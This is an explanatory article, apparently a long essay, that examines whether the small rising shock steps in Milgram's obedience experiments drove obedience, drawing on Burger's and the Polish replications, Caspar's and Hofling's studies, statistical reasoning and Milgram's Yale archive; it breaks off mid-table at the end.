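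The number of refusals would have to be much higher than that before groups of this size showed a reliable difference. Suppose 36 of 40 people reach 150 volts by steps. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups, the difference would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if 28 or fewer of another 40 agreed to give 150 volts at once. With groups of 20, if 17 people reached 150 volts by steps, the difference would be significant only if 10 or fewer in the other group agreed. In the 2025 experiment, for example, the number who reached 150 volts fell from 36 to 31 when participants first taught the learner the material themselves, and this was not significant.

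We can also work out roughly what foot-in-the-door predicts. For requests to help a good cause, Ferguson and colleagues put the effect at 0.44 standard deviations. A common conversion turns this into a ratio of odds:

e^(0.44 × π/√3) ≈ 2.2

If 90 per cent of people reach 150 volts by steps, the odds of reaching it are 9 to 1. Dividing by 2.2 gives odds of about 4 to 1, so about 80 per cent should agree to give 150 volts as their first shock. An experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and one with 40 in each group would usually miss it. The effect in Milgram's procedure could be larger, because people agree to nine smaller shocks before the tenth rather than one small request. It could also be smaller, because the shocks appear to hurt someone.

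The steps may matter more for stronger shocks. If Burger is right that hardly anyone would press the 450-volt switch first, the difference from Milgram's 65 per cent would be obvious with 20 people in each group. But half of them would have to go through Milgram's full procedure, which Grzyb and Dolinski say is no longer feasible for ethical reasons. So psychologists can test the small steps only with weaker shocks, where they expect a modest effect.

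### A better test

The learner's cries may also distort the comparison. In the laboratory's 2017 experiment, the learner grunted at the first three shocks and cried out in pain at the next seven, more loudly as the shocks got stronger. Five of the 40 participants refused, one at the fourth switch, one at the seventh and three at the eighth. Nobody who reached the 150-volt switch refused to press it.

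Someone asked to start at 150 volts has heard none of those cries. If the learner behaved the same way in the 2016 experiment, the early shocks may have made people more willing to continue while the cries made them less willing. If these effects roughly cancelled out, the experiment would show no difference even though the small steps had an effect.

A silent learner would avoid this problem. In Milgram's remote version, where the learner made no sound before 300 volts, all 40 men gave the 300-volt shock. An experimenter could repeat that version up to 300 volts with one group and ask a second group to start at 300 volts. If everyone in the first group obeyed again, just six refusals among 40 people in the second would be a statistically significant difference. An ethics board might well object, since 300 volts is twice the maximum in Burger's procedure.

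Even a clear difference would not show which part of the gradual procedure mattered. Someone who works up to 150 volts has already given nine shocks and has never faced a large jump. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter could add a group that gives nine shocks of 15 volts and is then ordered to give one of 150. If earlier obedience makes people continue, this group should obey about as often as the one that goes up gradually. If people mainly react to the size of each increase, it should obey no more often than the group asked for 150 volts at once.

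Doliński and Grzyb's 2025 paper still lists foot-in-the-door among the explanations for Milgram's results. In the summary of a research grant registered in 2018, Doliński asks whether the technique could also help to reduce obedience. He asks the same about door-in-the-face, the reverse technique, in which someone gets people to agree to a request by first making a larger one that they turn down. For example, a man who refuses to give a 150-volt shock might feel that he has to give one of 75 volts.

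### Steps that nobody in authority ordered

Milgram varied who wanted the teacher to increase the shocks, but never the size of the steps. Comparing those versions of the experiment gives some idea of the effect the steps could have without the experimenter's orders.

When teachers chose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 reached 450 volts, although going up one switch at a time would have taken them all there. Giving shocks evidently didn't make these people want to give stronger ones. But this is a weak test of the foot-in-the-door effect, which depends on someone making a larger request, because nobody asked these teachers to give stronger shocks.

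In another version, which Haslam and colleagues call group choice, the participant was one of three teachers. The other two were actors who named a shock level before he did and always wanted to go higher. The learner got the lowest of the three levels, so the participant could keep the shock down on his own. Seven of 40 still went to 450 volts. If the actors had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between seven and one would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

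Milgram also ran a version in which the experimenter left the room without saying which shocks to use, and a fellow participant, again an actor, suggested going up a level at each mistake. Four of 20 people went to the highest shock, compared with 25 of 40 when the experimenter stayed and gave the orders himself. The panel and the proposed steps were the same, so most people evidently needed more than a series of small increases and someone urging them on.

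The experimenter was also out of the room, which makes it harder to say what they needed. In a version where he told the teacher to keep increasing the shocks and then left, nine of 40 went to the end, about the same share as with the ordinary man. So his absence might account for most of the drop.

A lesser-known version counts against that. In both versions the experimenter left and a fellow participant wanted the shocks to rise, but in this one the experimenter had given him the authority to choose the levels, and 11 of 20 people went to the end. Haslam and colleagues think few people obeyed the ordinary man in the earlier version because nobody had ordered higher shocks, not because people refuse to follow someone of their own rank. That fits the results, but with only 20 people in each version, the difference between four and 11 just reaches significance, and a few different decisions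 would have removed the gap.

Together, the versions suggest that people can push others up the shock series without any authority. When actors posing as participants proposed higher shocks, 11 of 60 people went to 450 volts, against one of 40 who chose alone. A gap that large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But this is evidence about pressure from other people. The actors never proposed a large jump, so we don't know whether fewer people would have reached 450 volts if the actors had asked for 100 volts more each time.

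### Orders without rising steps

If people obey just as readily when the demand never grows, then obedience does not require gradual escalation, at least for some kinds of harm. The best evidence on this comes from the psychologist Emilie Caspar's studies, in which people follow orders to give real electric shocks.

Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers in her earlier work disobeyed her. Of these, 21 refused to shock another person, three pressed the opposite button whatever she told them to do, and three gave shocks when she had ordered them not to.

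Caspar's 2021 experiment shows how this kind of study works. Two volunteers take turns as the agent, who gives shocks, and the victim, who receives them. Before they begin, Caspar finds a level that is mildly painful for each of them. She raises the current in small steps and asks each time whether it hurts, whether the person could cope with up to 100 such shocks, and whether she may go higher. The shock stays at the level she found throughout the task, so the only small steps are the ones the future victim agrees to beforehand.

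The agent sits alone, hears the orders through headphones and sees the victim's hand muscles twitch on a screen at each shock. In 64 of 96 trials the order is to give a shock, and in the other 32 it is not to. Caspar chose more orders to shock because she assumed that people would become more willing to refuse the more often they were told to cause pain. Foot-in-the-door predicts the opposite. Her assumption was a reason for the design and not a finding, but repetition could also make people less willing to obey.

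Caspar designed the 2021 experiment to get more disobedience, since she could hardly study it when almost everyone obeyed. Of the 180 volunteers, 108 said they had deliberately disobeyed. In three of the six versions she gave people no reason for the task, and 71 of 90 disobeyed, compared with 37 of 90 in the three versions with a scientific purpose. The shocks never got stronger in any version, so step size cannot explain why disobedience was rare in one version and common in another.

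Caspar's orders roughly doubled how often people gave shocks, without any gradual increase in the shocks. In four versions, the same people also went through a round in which they were free to choose. They gave a shock in 32 per cent of those trials, compared with 68 per cent of the trials in which the experimenter ordered one.

In a well-known hospital study, almost all the nurses were ready to give an excessive dose of a drug without first being asked to give smaller ones. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a doctor telephone nurses on duty, who didn't know him, and ask them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to do it before an observer stopped them.

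In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar study using a drug that nurses knew well. The order came from a doctor whose name the nurses recognised, and they could talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Nearly everyone had complied in the earlier study, although the demand came all at once in both. A nurse who knows the drug can judge the danger for herself, and a colleague can tell her that the order looks wrong. Either of these could have mattered more than whether the request came in steps.

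The table sets these studies beside Milgram's.

| Study | Did the demand rise in steps? | Who asked for it? | Went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, experimenter in the room | Yes | Experimenter | 25 of 40 |
| Milgram, fellow participant put in charge | Yes | Fellow participant with authority | 11 of 20 |
| Milgram, ordinary man | Yes | Fellow participant without authority | 4 of 20 |
| Milgram, group choice | Yes | Two fellow teachers | 7 of 40 |
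| Milgram, free choice | Only if the teacher wished | Nobody | 1 of 40 |
| Caspar, earlier studies | No | Experimenter | all but 27 of about 800 |
| Hofling, nurses | No | Unknown doctor | 21 of 22 |
| Rank and Jacobson, nurses | No | Known doctor | 2 of 18 |

The table can't show whether small steps add to the effect of authority, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Milgram's teachers believed, or were supposed to believe, that they might be seriously injuring a man who wanted to stop. Caspar's agents gave a shock that the other person had agreed to and that they would have to take themselves, or already had. When 70 people in her 2021 experiment gave their reasons for obeying, 17 mentioned that the shocks were tolerable. The volunteers also influenced each other, as those who gave shocks in the second half tended to behave much as their partners had in the first. This couldn't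 happen in Milgram's experiments, because the learner never got a turn to give shocks.

Obedience also means different things in these studies. Milgram counted a teacher who refused after giving 25 shocks as disobedient, while Hofling's nurses had only one order to accept or refuse. The doctor in Hofling's study didn't build up to his request, but hospital nurses have already carried out many doctors' orders, and years of following smaller ones may have made these nurses more likely to obey.

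So an authority can get people to do something mildly harmful, and occasionally something dangerous, without small steps. Milgram's experimenter may still have needed them to get people to 450 volts, because someone who accepts an order for a tolerable shock might refuse a first order for one that could kill.

### Can Milgram's own data settle it?

Haslam and colleagues put the overall rate of obedience at 43.6 per cent, across 21 versions of Milgram's experiment with 740 participants in total. To try to find out which features of the experiments affected that rate, they coded each version on 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of obedience while holding the others constant.

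Eight of the 14 features made a difference. The table shows how many people reached 450 volts with and without each of these eight, before any adjustment. For the learner's closeness, it combines the version where he sat in the same room as the teacher and the version where the teacher held his hand to the shock plate.

| Feature | Versions with it | Reached 450 volts with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
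| Nobody ordered higher shocks | 3 | 12% | 49% |
| Two fellow teachers refused | 1 | 10% | 46% |
| Another person pressed the switches | 1 | 93% | 41% |
| Learner in the same room or touching the teacher | 2 | 35% | 45% |
| Experimenter left the room | 4 | 33% | 46% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 1 | 15% | 44% |
| Fellow participant took the experimenter's place | 2 | 38% | 44% |
| Two experimenters disagreed | 1 | 20% | 44% |

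Leaving out the order had the strongest effect. With the other features held constant, it cut the odds of reaching 450 volts to about one sixteenth of what they were otherwise. Surprisingly, obedience after the adjustment was higher when a fellow participant took the experimenter's place, even though the unadjusted rate was slightly lower. Haslam and colleagues suspect this finding is unreliable, because the features overlap too much for the regression to separate them well.

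The same problem affects other results. Four of the eight features occur in only one version each, so the regression can't separate each feature's effect from the effect of anything else unusual about its version. Milgram came up with many of the versions as he went along and didn't plan them as a systematic comparison.

Step size is not among the 14 features, and adding it wouldn't have helped, because it never varied. To estimate the effect of something, a regression needs cases in which it differs. In the simplest case, with one feature x and one outcome y, the estimated effect is

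effect of x = covariance of x and y ÷ variance of x.

If every version uses steps of 15 volts, step size has zero variance and zero covariance with obedience. Its estimated effect is the covariance divided by the variance, which is zero divided by zero, so the data contain no information about the effect of step size and still wouldn't if Milgram had tested 74,000 people instead of 740.

Small steps may have been essential to the high rates of obedience and still explain none of the differences between Milgram's versions. Comparing versions that all used small steps can't show whether the steps raised obedience. Similarly, comparing house fires might show why some houses burned more than others, but it can't show that fire needs oxygen, because every house had oxygen.

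The versions without an order to increase the shocks come closest to an exception, because the teacher could have gone up by more than one switch, or not at all. But when the experimenter did order an increase, he asked for the next switch up, so the order and the small step always came together. The strongest effect in the synthesis is therefore the effect of an order to go up one level, and we can't tell from Milgram's data whether an order to go up ten levels would have worked as well.

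## What did Burger's partial replication and later ones establish?

In 2006, Jerry Burger repeated the first third of Milgram's Experiment 5. After the learner demanded to be let out, 28 of 40 people were ready to carry on, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's original at Yale. Burger's paper, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), gave psychologists a version that an ethics board would accept, and researchers in Poland have since used it several times. These studies stop at the tenth switch, so they cover only nine of the 29 small increases.

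### How Burger changed the experiment

Burger recruited 70 adults and paid each $50. For 40 of them he followed the script of Experiment 5 closely, with the same 30 switches, four prods and mention of heart trouble. After the tenth shock, at 150 volts, the learner demanded to be let out. If the participant still began to read the next question, Burger counted that person as willing to continue, and the experimenter ended the session before an eleventh shock.

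At Yale, 79 per cent of those who passed this point had continued to the end, so he argued that a participant's decision there gives a reasonable estimate of what they would have done later. Stopping there also spares people the worst of the stress. The psychologist Arthur Miller found this convincing in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram"* (2009).

Burger also screened out volunteers who had heard of Milgram's experiments or who seemed likely to find the session too upsetting. He gave participants a sample shock of 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45. He told them right after the session that the shocks were fake, whereas Milgram told most of his participants only that the shocks had been milder than they seemed, and revealed the full truth in a later report.

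Participants also heard repeatedly that they could leave at any time and keep the money. Miller points out that this contradicts the fourth prod, in which the experimenter tells people they have no other choice. If the reminders had any effect, they probably lowered obedience, since a person who remembered them knew the fourth prod was false.

### Seventy per cent against 82.5

Burger's rate was 12.5 percentage points below Milgram's. With 40 people in each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Alan Elms, Milgram's research assistant in the summer of 1961, had told audiences for years that he expected people to have become less obedient. In *Obedience Lite* (Elms, 2009), he conceded that the difference was not close to statistically significant.

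Burger's result doesn't show that obedience stayed the same. His and Milgram's results are consistent with anything from a fall of as much as 31 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Burger did establish that, 45 years later and despite the reminders, a procedure much like Milgram's could still get most people past the learner's demand for release. Men and women obeyed about equally often.

### A refusal that made little difference

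The other 30 participants first watched someone else refuse. An actor posing as a second teacher began the test with the participant sitting alongside. The actor refused to go on after the 90-volt shock, and the experimenter asked the participant to take over. Burger expected this example to help participants refuse, because they were torn between the experimenter and the learner. But 19 of the 30 (63 per cent) were ready to go past 150 volts, close to the 70 per cent who continued without an example.

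This seems to contradict Milgram, who found that only four of 40 people went to the end when two fellow teachers refused, but Miller lists three differences between the studies. Burger used one refuser instead of two, made the refusal less dramatic, and placed it before the participant had done anything. Milgram's first actor refused at 150 volts, where Burger's sessions ended. Some of Burger's 19 might well have quit over the next 20 switches, as nearly everybody did in Milgram's study.

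Burger thought that seeing one person refuse gave participants too little information about how others normally behave, and he took the high obedience as a sign of how strongly the situation pushed them to go along. Miller replies that Burger could just as easily have credited the power of the situation if seeing the refusal had reduced obedience. Burger's explanation would fit either result, so the high obedience doesn't support it.

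The condition is more interesting as evidence about the early steps. These participants had not pressed the first six switches and started at 105 volts, so they had given four shocks instead of ten by the time the learner demanded to be let out. If giving shocks commits people to giving more, they should have found it easier to stop, and the actor's example should have made it easier still. Yet they went on almost as often as the people who had started at 15 volts.

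This is only weak evidence against commitment. The difference between 63 and 70 per cent is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a drop of 29 points to a rise of 16. The participants had also sat through the first six shocks, so they may have felt involved in them, or at least got used to them. Still, this is a rare case of people joining the shock series partway up, and they didn't refuse in large numbers.

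### From 150 to 450 volts

Burger's results invite a simple calculation. If 70 per cent of people would go past 150 volts, and 79 per cent of those would reach the end, then

0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55,

so about 55 per cent would have given the 450-volt shock. The second number comes from 33 people at Yale, however, and nothing in Burger's study tests whether it still holds. His own data allow any result from 0 to 70 per cent, because all 28 of the people who were ready to continue might have refused at the next switch, or none of them might ever have done so.

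The selection effect behind the 79 per cent also makes it risky to apply the number to another group. Twelve people left by 150 volts in Burger's study, compared with seven in Milgram's, and the right way to extrapolate depends on why. Burger's participants may have been no more likely to refuse overall, with some refusers leaving earlier. Then 14 of 40 would refuse in total, as at Yale, and only two of them would be among the remaining 28. Or people may have become more inclined to refuse at every stage. Refusals up to 150 volts were 1.7 times as common as at Yale, and if later refusals had risen by the same factor, 36 per cent of the 28 would have dropped out instead of 21 per cent.

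| What the 28 people would have done | Share of the 28 reaching 450 volts | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All refuse later | 0% | 0% |
| Later refusals rise as much as early ones | 64% | 45% |
| Same as in Experiment 5 | 79% | 55% |
| Same number of refusers as at Yale, but some leave earlier | 93% | 65% |
| Nobody refuses later | 100% | 70% |

The two alternatives in the middle of the table seem about as plausible as the usual assumption, and their answers differ by 20 percentage points. Even if the 79 per cent applied exactly, random error in the two small groups would leave a range of roughly 42 to 72 per cent. So 55 per cent is a fair guess, but it is too uncertain to cite as the share of people who would go to 450 volts today, or as evidence of a decline from Milgram's 65 per cent.

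### The case against "obedience lite"

Elms thinks that Burger's precautions may have raised obedience. Burger excluded people who knew of Milgram's experiments, and those who remembered the lesson might have refused. He also excluded people whom the screeners judged too easily upset, and they might have refused too. Finally, participants who had felt only a 15-volt shock, which Elms describes as a slight tickle, may have concluded that the machine wasn't very dangerous.

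His first point is the weakest, because anyone who recognises the experiment knows the shocks are fake, so their refusal would tell us little. The point about upset volunteers is harder to dismiss. According to Miller, Burger screened out well over half of his original volunteers. If he had excluded exactly half, and only half of those would have gone past 150 volts, the rate among all volunteers would have been 60 per cent instead of 70. But the reminders about leaving would have lowered the rate Burger found, and no one has measured either effect.

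Elms objects more broadly that stopping at 150 volts takes away most of what made the original results resemble obedience in a war or a massacre. He watched about 100 of Milgram's participants through the laboratory's two-way mirrors and was struck that they carried on despite the learner's screams and their own distress, most of which came after 150 volts. Psychologists already knew that people will obey an experimenter in milder tasks, such as eating a stack of bitter crackers.

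Miller adds that Burger published nothing about how his participants felt. Milgram counted his own participants' distress as one of his two main findings, since it showed people obeying an order they plainly hated. If Burger's participants were calm, they may have been doing something different from Milgram's. Miller suggests that people might obey fairly willingly at the lower switches, and may only later start to rationalise what they have done or see themselves differently.

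Burger wrote that he was as confident as a psychologist can be that his results could be compared with Milgram's. Miller calls a direct comparison ill advised. Burger has the better case on how many people go past the tenth switch, at 150 volts, because his participants went through nearly the same session as Milgram's up to that point. What happened to Milgram's participants at 300 volts can't have affected what they did at 150. The two studies can't be compared beyond the tenth switch, and even up to that point the screening, the milder sample shock and the reminders affect the comparison.

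Elms also questions how much a choice at 150 volts tells us about what comes later. In the eight versions that Packer analysed, 63 per cent of the people who refused did so at a different voltage. Burger's procedure would have recorded the refusals before 150 volts, but counted anyone who refused later as willing to continue. Elms recalls that he and Milgram used to compete at predicting who would obey. They thought they could spot tipping points after which a person was likely to continue to the final shock, but their predictions never became fully accurate.

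### Why 90 per cent in Poland is not more than 70 in California

Psychologists at SWPS University in Wrocław have run Burger's shortened version several times, and more of their participants reached the last permitted switch than his 70 per cent might suggest. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues tested 40 men and 40 women in the first of these studies to attract wide attention, *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017).

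| Polish study | Condition | Pressed the tenth switch |
|---|---|---|
| Doliński and colleagues, 2017 | Male or female learner | 72 of 80 |
| Grzyb and Doliński, 2017 | Standard | 17 of 20 |
| Grzyb and Doliński, 2017 | Participant expected to swap places with the learner | 18 of 20 |
| Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025 | Participant only tested the learner | 36 of 40 |
| Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025 | Participant taught the learner first | 31 of 40 |

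Altogether, 174 of 200 people (87 per cent) pressed the tenth switch. A reader might conclude that Poles are more obedient than Americans, or that people have become more obedient since 2006. In *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*, a news article about the 80-person study, Jacobs compares the study's 90 per cent with 85 per cent for Milgram and mentions Poland's turn towards authoritarian government.

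But the Polish studies and Burger's defined obedience differently. In Wrocław, participants were fully obedient if they pressed the 150-volt switch. In Burger's study, the learner demanded to be let out after that switch was pressed, and participants counted as obedient only if they were willing to go on after hearing him. Someone who pressed the switch but refused to continue after the demand would count as obedient in Wrocław and disobedient in Burger's study.

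This difference matters because the demand for release made so many of Milgram's participants stop. To compare the results properly, we would need to know how many of the 12 people who refused in Burger's main group had pressed the tenth switch before refusing. His rate by the Polish count would be 100 per cent if all of them had and 70 per cent if none had, and the Polish figures fall inside that range.

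Grzyb and Doliński say that in their 2025 experiment they removed the learner's last cry to be let out, to make the session less stressful. The script they published in 2017 contains no such demand either. Live Science's *Infamous 1960s Study Repeated* describes recorded screams in the 80-person study and reports that the experimenter asked "Do you think it hurts?" just after the participant pressed the last switch. Even if the learner in that study asked to be let out at 150 volts, he did so too late to affect whether anyone gave that shock.

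The Polish group based its procedure on Milgram's second version, in which the learner protests aloud but does not mention heart trouble. That alone doesn't explain why the demand to be released is missing, because in Scientific American's description of that version, the learner cries out at 150 volts for the experimenter to get him out.

Another difference was that participants in the Polish experiments had no standing instruction to raise the shock, and had to wait after each mistake for the experimenter to tell them to press the next switch. This may have made it easier to leave the responsibility to him, or given them more chances to object. It is one more reason not to read much into the difference between the two percentages.

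The series does show that participants rarely refused or argued during the first ten steps. In Grzyb and Doliński's 2017 experiment, only four of the 35 people who pressed all ten switches needed even a "Please continue". Obedience hardly changed when participants expected to sit in the learner's chair next.

Such high obedience makes it hard to find out what lowers it. In the 80-person study, three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, according to a press release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Only eight people refused in total, so that means six refused with a female learner and two with a male one. If the two groups were equal in size, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

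The 2025 experiment had the same problem. Teaching the learner first did not significantly reduce obedience, but participants who did this needed significantly more prods. Grzyb and Dolinski think many of these hesitant people would have refused if the experiment had continued, because hesitation often came before refusal in Milgram's sessions. They may be right, but they can't check because their sessions ended at the tenth switch.

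### Experiments that went further

A few researchers have gone past 150 volts by making the learner, or the whole situation, less real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated woman as the learner. The 34 participants knew that she was not real and that nobody received any shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks, and only one stopped before the sixteenth. The other 11, who communicated with her by text, all gave all 20.

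Slater and colleagues wanted to know whether people would respond to a virtual person as if she were real. To some extent they did, in what they reported and in their physical signs of stress. Because the study was not designed to measure obedience, we can learn little from the few early refusals about how many people would hurt a real person. The refusals do suggest that people can feel distressed about what they are doing even when they know it is harmless.

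*Shock Treatment*, a 2015 restaging, used professional actors as teachers. They developed characters with a director, who did not tell them what would happen, and then faced several of Milgram's versions in character. All 14 went to at least 195 volts, and their average highest shock was 301 volts. The average in the matching versions at Yale was 345 volts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results are close, but actors placed in a scene by a director have a professional reason to keep it going.

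The study closest to a full repeat took place in a television studio. Jean-Léon Beauvois, Didier Courbet and Dominique Oberlé described it in 2012 in *The Prescriptive Power of the Television Host*. Contestants believed they were helping to test a new French game show. In front of a studio audience, a host told them to punish another contestant, who was an actor, with shocks that rose to 460 volts. In the standard version, about 81 per cent continued to 460 volts.

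This gives Burger's extrapolation a little support. If 81 per cent of all contestants finished, then at least 81 per cent of those who passed 150 volts must have finished too, which is close to Milgram's 79 per cent. So people apparently still continue to the end at about that rate in at least one modern setting. But a television studio adds an audience, cameras and a show that a refusal would spoil, and contestants may have trusted the broadcaster not to let anyone die on stage.

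Transcripts of language models playing the teacher are not evidence about people, because the models' training text includes many accounts of Milgram's results, and no person in the simulation has to decide whether to hurt someone.

### What the first ten steps can test

An experimenter who stops at 150 volts can still learn something about escalation. People hear the learner suffer before they press that switch, the tenth, and the experimenter can compare people who start at different points on the panel. Burger came close to making this comparison by accident in his refusing-model condition, and Doliński and Grzyb made it deliberately in their single-shock test.

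Experiments without electric shocks have also tested whether early harm leads to later harm. In a 2007 series that Miller mentions, Andy Martens and colleagues had people put bugs into what looked like a killing machine. They varied how many bugs each person killed in a practice round, then let everyone kill at their own pace. Killing more at first led to killing more afterwards, but only among people who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs. This fits Milgram's suggestion that people go on to justify what they have already done, since those who felt more similar to the bugs would have had more to justify. Killing bugs is very different from shocking a man with a heart condition, but the experimenters controlled how much harm people did at the start, which Milgram never did.

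A shortened experiment can't test whether small steps carry people past the limits they would have set for themselves. The people Milgram asked to predict their own behaviour expected, on average, to go no higher than about 146 volts, according to figures in *Shock Treatment*. The tenth switch is at 150 volts, so a participant who presses it has gone about as far as the average person predicted, and there may be no difference between prediction and behaviour for the small steps to explain. At Yale, that difference appeared over the next 20 switches, after the learner had asked to leave and the experimenter had told people to continue anyway. For those switches, Milgram's original records are still the best evidence from participants who believed they were hurting someone.

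## What do the recordings and files from Yale show?

Milgram's counts show the switch at which each person stopped, but not how those who continued got from one switch to the next. To find out, researchers have studied his tapes and papers, which Yale University now keeps.

SNAC's online catalogue entry, *Stanley Milgram papers 1927-1993*, lists letters, data files, writings and recordings that fill about 28 metres of shelf. The papers include a four-page plan, *Sketch for a Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1960), and *Data Analysis Cards* (1963), 919 pages of participants' coded comments. The archive opened in the mid-1990s. Russell used Milgram's notes and research proposals to reconstruct how he designed the experiment. The writer Gina Perry studied recordings and files, and later worked with three colleagues on an unpublished analysis of questionnaires.

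Others have concentrated on the session tapes. Matthew Hollander and a colleague analysed 117 of them. In *Milgram and Beyond*, the psychologist David Kaposi proposed to analyse 210, and he has reported on smaller sets of 140 and 136. These samples probably share many recordings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments would be.

### How Milgram arrived at 30 switches

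Milgram thought of rising shocks before he thought of having an experimenter order them. He had worked for Solomon Asch, who showed that people will often go along with a group's obviously wrong judgement about the length of a line. As Russell tells it, Milgram wanted to see whether a group could lead someone to give stronger and stronger shocks. For comparison, he needed to know what a person would do without the group. But someone alone had no obvious reason to raise the shocks, so Milgram had the experimenter order them to. When his students tried this version in late 1960, the result astonished him, and this version became the main experiment.

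About 60 per cent of participants in that first pilot continued to the last switch, according to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. The students' homemade shock machine had 12 switches instead of 30. If it covered the same 450 volts, the average step was 37.5 volts, two and a half times as large as in the official versions. Yet the share who finished was close to Milgram's 65 per cent.

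This pilot is the nearest Milgram came to testing larger steps, but it's a poor test. The students were unconvincing actors and their machine looked fake, so Milgram suspected that some people finished because they didn't believe in the shocks. Participants could also see the learner dimly through a screen, which may have made it harder to continue. The pilot gives some reason to doubt that high obedience required as many as 30 switches, but we can't infer from it how larger steps would have affected obedience in a convincing experiment.

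Milgram changed many other things after watching the pilots. Some participants had said that the learner could leave whenever he wanted, and in December 1960 Milgram proposed that the experimenter answer by taking responsibility and telling them to go on. Packer later thought the learner's right to leave was the reason so many participants refused at 150 volts. Other participants in the pilots looked away from the learner while they shocked him, which gave Milgram the idea of putting a wall between them.

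Russell uses two of Milgram's terms for these features. Binding factors, in which he includes the payment, the prods and the rising shocks, make it harder for participants to leave. Strain-resolving mechanisms make the task less upsetting. For the rising shocks, Russell relies on research into the foot-in-the-door effect, because the archive has no comparison that isolates their effect.

Russell thinks the most powerful feature was the shock generator, because pressing a switch is much easier than hitting someone. He suggests imagining the experiment with participants using a fist or a baton instead. Blows can also get harder in small steps, so if few people would finish that version, small steps can't be enough without an easy and impersonal way of causing harm.

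### Did Milgram manufacture the result?

Milgram wanted his first official experiment to produce a high rate of obedience, because he thought a low one would surprise nobody. Edward Jones, one of the reviewers who rejected his first article, called the experiment at best a "triumph of social engineering".

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, goes further and argues that Milgram constructed his bleak conclusion rather than discovering it. Lönnqvist says Milgram adjusted the procedure until most people obeyed, edited his film of the experiments to play down resistance, and timed the first sessions to coincide with the climax of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Lönnqvist accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behaviour, but not that they settle what human nature is like.

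The archive supports much of this. Milgram omitted from his 1974 book the version in which people were told to shock a friend or relative. Only three of 20 continued to the last shock, and he had privately called it as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as could be found. Russell suspects Milgram feared what critics of his ethics would say about it, since one father had been pressed to shock his own son.

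But Milgram also adjusted the procedure to lower obedience, by adding the pounding on the wall. He could raise or lower the rate because people responded to what he changed. The 65 per cent rate is therefore a poor measure of how obedient people are in general, but we may still learn from the differences between versions what makes people more or less likely to obey.

### An experimenter who left his script

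Those differences are informative only if the experimenter behaved much the same way in every version, and the tapes give reason to doubt that he did. According to Russell, Perry found that in the early versions the experimenter ended the session once a participant had resisted the fourth prod, as the rules required. Near the end of the research, in the version with women, he told one participant 26 times to go on. Stephen Gibson found that the experimenter used prods out of order, changed their wording and added five prods that Milgram never mentioned in print. In one session the experimenter left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to continue.

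By Milgram's rules, a woman who resisted the fourth prod had refused, but if the experimenter kept insisting and she gave in, she was counted as obedient. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan therefore considers it misleading to conclude that women obeyed as often as men, even though 26 of 40 were counted as obedient in each group. This objection applies less to the remote version, because it came first, when the experimenter was apparently still following the rules.

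Gibson partly defends Milgram, arguing that researchers never achieve complete standardisation. Russell adds that later experimenters have repeated the basic procedure and usually found similarly high obedience. Those replications are good evidence against the idea that the improvised prods produced the high rates. They are less help in explaining why obedience differed between versions, because an experimenter who pushed harder in one version than in another could have caused part of the difference.

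Insisting 26 times was also far from typical. Kaposi went through the tapes of 140 sessions to account for everything the experimenter did. His Open University article, *‘Please continue’*, reports that the experimenter said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined. That prod almost always worked, but when the experimenter argued with participants, they tended to leave at once.

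That doesn't mean a polite phrase is more persuasive than an argument. The experimenter said "Please continue" first at each new hesitation, so he often said it to people with only mild doubts. He used the later prods on people who had already resisted it, and he probably argued most with people who were about to leave anyway.

Still, "Please continue" could be enough to keep someone going very late in the series. Kaposi describes a woman who gave the 405-volt shock and heard silence instead of the earlier violent screams. She read out the next question, got no answer and asked whether the experimenter thought the learner was all right. He said "Please continue", and she announced 420 volts and pressed the switch. Kaposi thinks the experimenter did harm with the phrase by ignoring people's worries. He didn't have to convince the woman that the learner was safe, because she went on without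 an answer.

### Did participants believe in the shocks?

If participants thought the shocks were fake, the small steps didn't lead them past any moral limit. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people would have sensed that Yale would never put a volunteer in such danger. Milgram replied that 80.1 per cent of participants later said they had believed the shocks were fully or probably real.

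His assistant Taketo Murata had examined the question more closely, in an analysis that Milgram never published. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reports Murata's finding that in 18 of 23 versions, people who fully believed the learner was in pain stopped at a lower average shock than those who didn't. If belief and obedience were unrelated, so that each version was equally likely to go either way, this would happen in at least 18 versions about once in 190 times.

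The link is therefore probably real, but it's easy to exaggerate. spiked's *The Nazis were not ‘just following orders’* (2020) puts the number of questionnaires Perry's team examined at 656. The Stream, an online magazine, says half the participants had guessed the shocks were fake, which can't be right if four in five thought they were at least probably real. Murata's second group was everyone who did not *fully* believe, including people who had doubts but thought the learner was probably getting shocks.

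The Stream also quotes Perry as saying that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. To see what that could mean for Milgram's best-known result, suppose that half of the 40 people in Experiment 5 fully believed in the shocks, and that they were two and a half times as likely to refuse as the others. The 14 refusals would then divide like this:

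| | Refused | Reached 450 volts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
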